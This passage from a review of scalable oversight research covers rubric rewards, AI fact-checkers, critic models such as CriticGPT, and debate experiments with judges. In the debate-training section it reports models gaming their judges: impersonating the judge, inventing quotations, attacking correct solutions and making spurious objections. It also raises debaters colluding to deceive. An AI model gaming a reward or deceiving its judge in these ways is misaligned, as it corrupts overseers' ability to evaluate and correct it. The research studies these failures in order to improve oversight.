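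The most successful reward, called FORK, charges for every sentence. A language model splits the answer into sentences and decides whether each is factually correct and contributes enough to some item in the rubric. If several sentences address the same item, they share the credit for it, so repetition earns less. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and in its simplest form the reward is

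2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, eight of them necessary and correct, and covers 50% of the rubric. Its reward is 0.62. The model then adds ten more sentences, only two of them necessary and correct, and coverage rises to 60%. Precision falls from 80% to 50%, so the reward drops to 0.55, whereas a reward for coverage alone would have risen.

This is good evidence that a reward can keep most of the extra coverage without the padding. It is less clear how much the answers improved, because no people judged them and the results depended heavily on the judge's instructions. A variant of FORK that used criteria written for each question before training won only 20.7% of comparisons under the main judging prompt but 88.6% under another, where FORK itself won 84.8%. Training on an LLM judge's overall preference did nearly as well as FORK in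 the main comparison, though it covered less of the rubric. This method had an advantage in that comparison because its training reward closely resembled the test.

FORK also treats content as necessary only if the rubric covers it, so a useful warning that the rubric's writer didn't think of counts as padding, and an honest "I'm not sure" might too. Lamparth and colleagues apply their theory of bias substitution to rubric-based rewards too, and the length penalty in their experiment was associated with higher stated confidence. Ryu and colleagues scored their answers for completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, but not for whether the confidence expressed in them was justified.

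Penalties, like rewards, need to be checked against correct answers. Farrow and colleagues added criteria that named each type of error they had inserted, and the grader caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence. But it also flagged many real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. If it flagged 45% of real studies, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2, and a model trained on that penalty would learn to avoid citing recent research.

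## Do fact-checking aids, critiques and debate help judges find errors?

Even with a rubric that includes checking the drug dose in an answer, a rater who doesn't know the right dose has to guess. Developers can help by giving the rater new evidence, such as web pages relevant to a claim, a list of possible mistakes or an argument for the rival answer. This help usually comes from another AI model, which also makes mistakes, so raters have to judge the help as well as the answer.

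### Showing the sources or the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. For each sentence, the fact-checker listed the claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as a measure of confidence.

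The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual online raters working without it. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote.

Developers would most want people to check these doubtful sentences, so the researchers tested which parts of the fact-checker's work to show raters. They ran ten versions of the task, each with a separate group of about 72 people. Without help, raters were right about the doubtful sentences 69.3% of the time. The only form of help that raised this significantly, to 73.3%, was showing search results and selected quotations without any reasoning or verdict.

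| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

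Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict relied on them too much, even though the researchers had warned them that the verdict could be wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had suggested that raters might always defer to an AI that gave them the answer with a persuasive explanation.

The AI's verdict deserved little weight on these sentences. It was right 60.5% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 if it is equally accurate on true and false sentences. The same calculation gives a ratio of 2.3 for an unaided rater's own judgement. If half the sentences are true and the rater and the AI make independent errors, the rater is right in about 60% of their disagreements, so deferring to the AI usually replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A quotation can still be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

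By a later round of experiments, raters had gained practice, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. With that practice, quotations no longer helped them with the doubtful sentences, and showing them the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate.

The study's best result came from combining the AI's verdicts on sentences where it was confident with the raters' majority votes on the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time when raters saw quotations and 89.3% when they had no help. But the unaided raters had done the task earlier, and when more practised raters did it without help, the combination was right 90.3% of the time. The quotations may therefore account for only part of the two-point gain.

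People with access to evidence don't necessarily look for what would prove an answer wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 hard questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They told the freelancers that most answers were right, and 75% were. The freelancers researched each question online for about 20 minutes, and half also had a list of points to check that GPT-4 had written. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer.

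After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any claim in an answer made people more confident in its conclusion. The lists of suggested questions may also have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert. Ten other people researched the questions GPT-4 had answered, without seeing its answers, and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen the answers.

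### Errors found and errors invented

A critique gives the rater a specific possible mistake to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to comment on ChatGPT's code. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A rater who would never have thought of this can test it by creating a folder called "/safedir2".

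To test CriticGPT, contractors hid subtle bugs in programs ChatGPT had written and recorded them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the programs, typically for about 50 minutes each. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than these reviewers did. When ChatGPT had made the mistakes itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

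Models that caught more bugs also tended to invent more. OpenAI could adjust the balance by generating 28 samples for each program and choosing the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false alarms and trivial complaints. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques were more thorough than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. The edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own.

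How readily a critic should flag errors depends on whether the rater can check its complaints. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug. A cautious critic flags 10 of these and 4 of the 80 sound programs, so it is 10 times as likely to flag a buggy program as a sound one. A thorough critic flags 16 of the buggy programs and 40 of the sound ones, so it is only 1.6 times as likely to flag a buggy one. The thorough critic is more useful to a rater who can test each complaint, because it helps them find six more buggy programs. But a rater who accepts every flag without checking will reject half of the sound programs.

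OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they said the problem substantially lowered their rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Critiques may not have caused the whole difference, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with. The reviewers also had no answer key, so some may have accepted false alarms.

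Newer AI critics still make both useful and mistaken criticisms. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews of papers submitted to AAAI-26, an AI conference. Survey respondents valued the AI for catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed, but complained of excessive length, nitpicking and factual mistakes. The way possible errors are presented may also affect whether people find them. In a controlled study reported in *ExCritique* (2026), participants found more faulty AI explanations with an interactive visual tool than with a baseline tool.

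### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the effect of adding a critic on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known solutions. In both conditions, a stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one, the stronger model also acted as a critic, telling the judge whether it agreed with the solution and why.

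The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
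| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

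In the three pairs where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, so it had little to add. The judges in those pairs also checked less for themselves after reading a critique and tended to summarise the critic's opinion, much as a reader might trust a citation without opening it. With only five pairs, though, the researchers couldn't separate these explanations from differences in the models' general ability.

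A model can often recognise mistakes in answers it couldn't have produced. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 15.7% of a set of questions correctly, but its verdicts as a critic matched those of the much stronger GPT-5.4 95.3% of the time. This agreement means less if most of the answers were wrong, because a critic that rejected everything would also have a high agreement rate. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, every stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including those whose critiques didn't help. A developer choosing a critic should therefore compare it with the judge.

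### Debate and the neglected alternative

In a debate, two models argue for different answers to the same question, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute.

Debate could correct the habit of considering only one hypothesis. If one side in the island puzzle cited how common wide mouths are on Coral Island, the other would have a reason to give the matching figure for Shell Island.

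Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews these results. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer reading-comprehension questions. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were trained or selected to be more persuasive. But when a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues removed the debaters' information advantage, debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding relevant passages for the judge.

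Many of these experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Researchers usually assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a weak baseline for judging debate. Real chatbots mostly argue for answers they would give anyway. Recchia and colleagues therefore had 192 people question a chatbot that was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the people first read its arguments for both possible answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. Reading both arguments did make people more accurate when the chatbot's own answer was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

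Carro and colleagues tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology, for example in the history of supersonic airliners. They recruited 507 people across five experiments and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and changed from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser assigned to argue one side.

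The gain within the debate group was statistically significant, but the evidence that debate leads to accurate verdicts is weaker. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other. With groups of that size, chance could explain the nine-point difference in final accuracy, and the debate group's 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added almost nothing.

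Language models gained less consistently from the same debates. Among models given no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite significant. These judges often knew the answer already, so a debate could mislead them as well as help. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

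### Training models by debate

Debate may be more useful in training, where a model has time to find its judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the only reward. They then repeated the training with a critic, using the same model to write solutions as "Alice" and attack them as "Bob". The judge voted eight times on each solution. If a share r of the votes accepted it, Alice's reward was r and Bob's was 1 − r, before any penalties for format or length.

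Without Bob, Alice learned to win votes by deception. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob and reached 77.3% with training on the true answers.

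The experiment worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. In some runs Bob was told to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for winning, so it learned to attack them anyway.

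Kenton and colleagues discuss similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, which may explain why their results differed. Both studies used maths problems, where the researchers could check the answers, so it remains uncertain whether debate would prevent reward hacking on questions with no agreed answer.

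### Can persuasive style win?

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested persuasive style on 369 people. Each read a debate about a detective story in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, faulty logic, extra length or an early piece of information meant to anchor the judge's view. On average, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not that side was right. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself.

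Debaters who choose their own style might have less influence, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models. The longer speeches also included an additional reason, so the changes weren't purely stylistic.

People named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This suggests a strong position bias, but there were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first within each story, so the two stories in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier.

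One way to address the worry about style is to require debaters to support their claims with quotations that software has verified. This would stop some tricks, such as the one Bob adopted when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge. He began inventing quotations from Alice's solutions, which a simple text search could catch. But a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant or selective. Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use only facts from the story, and style still influenced the verdicts.

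Cross-examination is another possible safeguard. Recchia and colleagues studied 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the chatbot was wrong at first. In 40 of them, people had drawn out contradictions, combined information from different questions, or both. Cross-examination would be less effective against a model that gave consistent false answers. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the first critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Rebuttals did help Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge during training, though one debater, Alice, also began using capital letters and accusing the other, Bob.

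Directing judges towards the evidence may work better than giving the debaters more turns. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. This is only a correlation, and the physical evidence may have been clearer in some stories than in others.

### Scoring each item against every hypothesis

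Intelligence agencies have long had a method for making people compare hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer set out in eight steps in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence in a grid, then mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. They discount evidence that fits every explanation equally well and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

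Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses seems well suited to correcting pseudodiagnosticity, and he called it proven, but trials have been much less encouraging. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained analysts were better at assessing which information was useful, but their probability judgments were less coherent and slightly less accurate. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) discusses a 2019 trial by Whitesmith in which the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order of the evidence. Overall, six experiments show little or no benefit and possibly some harm, although parts of the method may be useful.

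The scoring may be part of the cause, because it discards the size of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a clue turns up 90% of the time if one explanation is true and 50% of the time if the other is. An analyst could reasonably mark it as consistent with both and ignore it, although its ratio is 1.8. Three independent clues like this have a combined ratio of 5.8, enough to raise belief in the first explanation from 50% to 85%. Dhami (2019) points out that the method also departs from Bayes' rule when one explanation starts out much more probable.

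A grid also can't supply facts the analyst doesn't have. A rater filling in a grid about two AI answers would have to guess how often wrong answers contain convincing citations.
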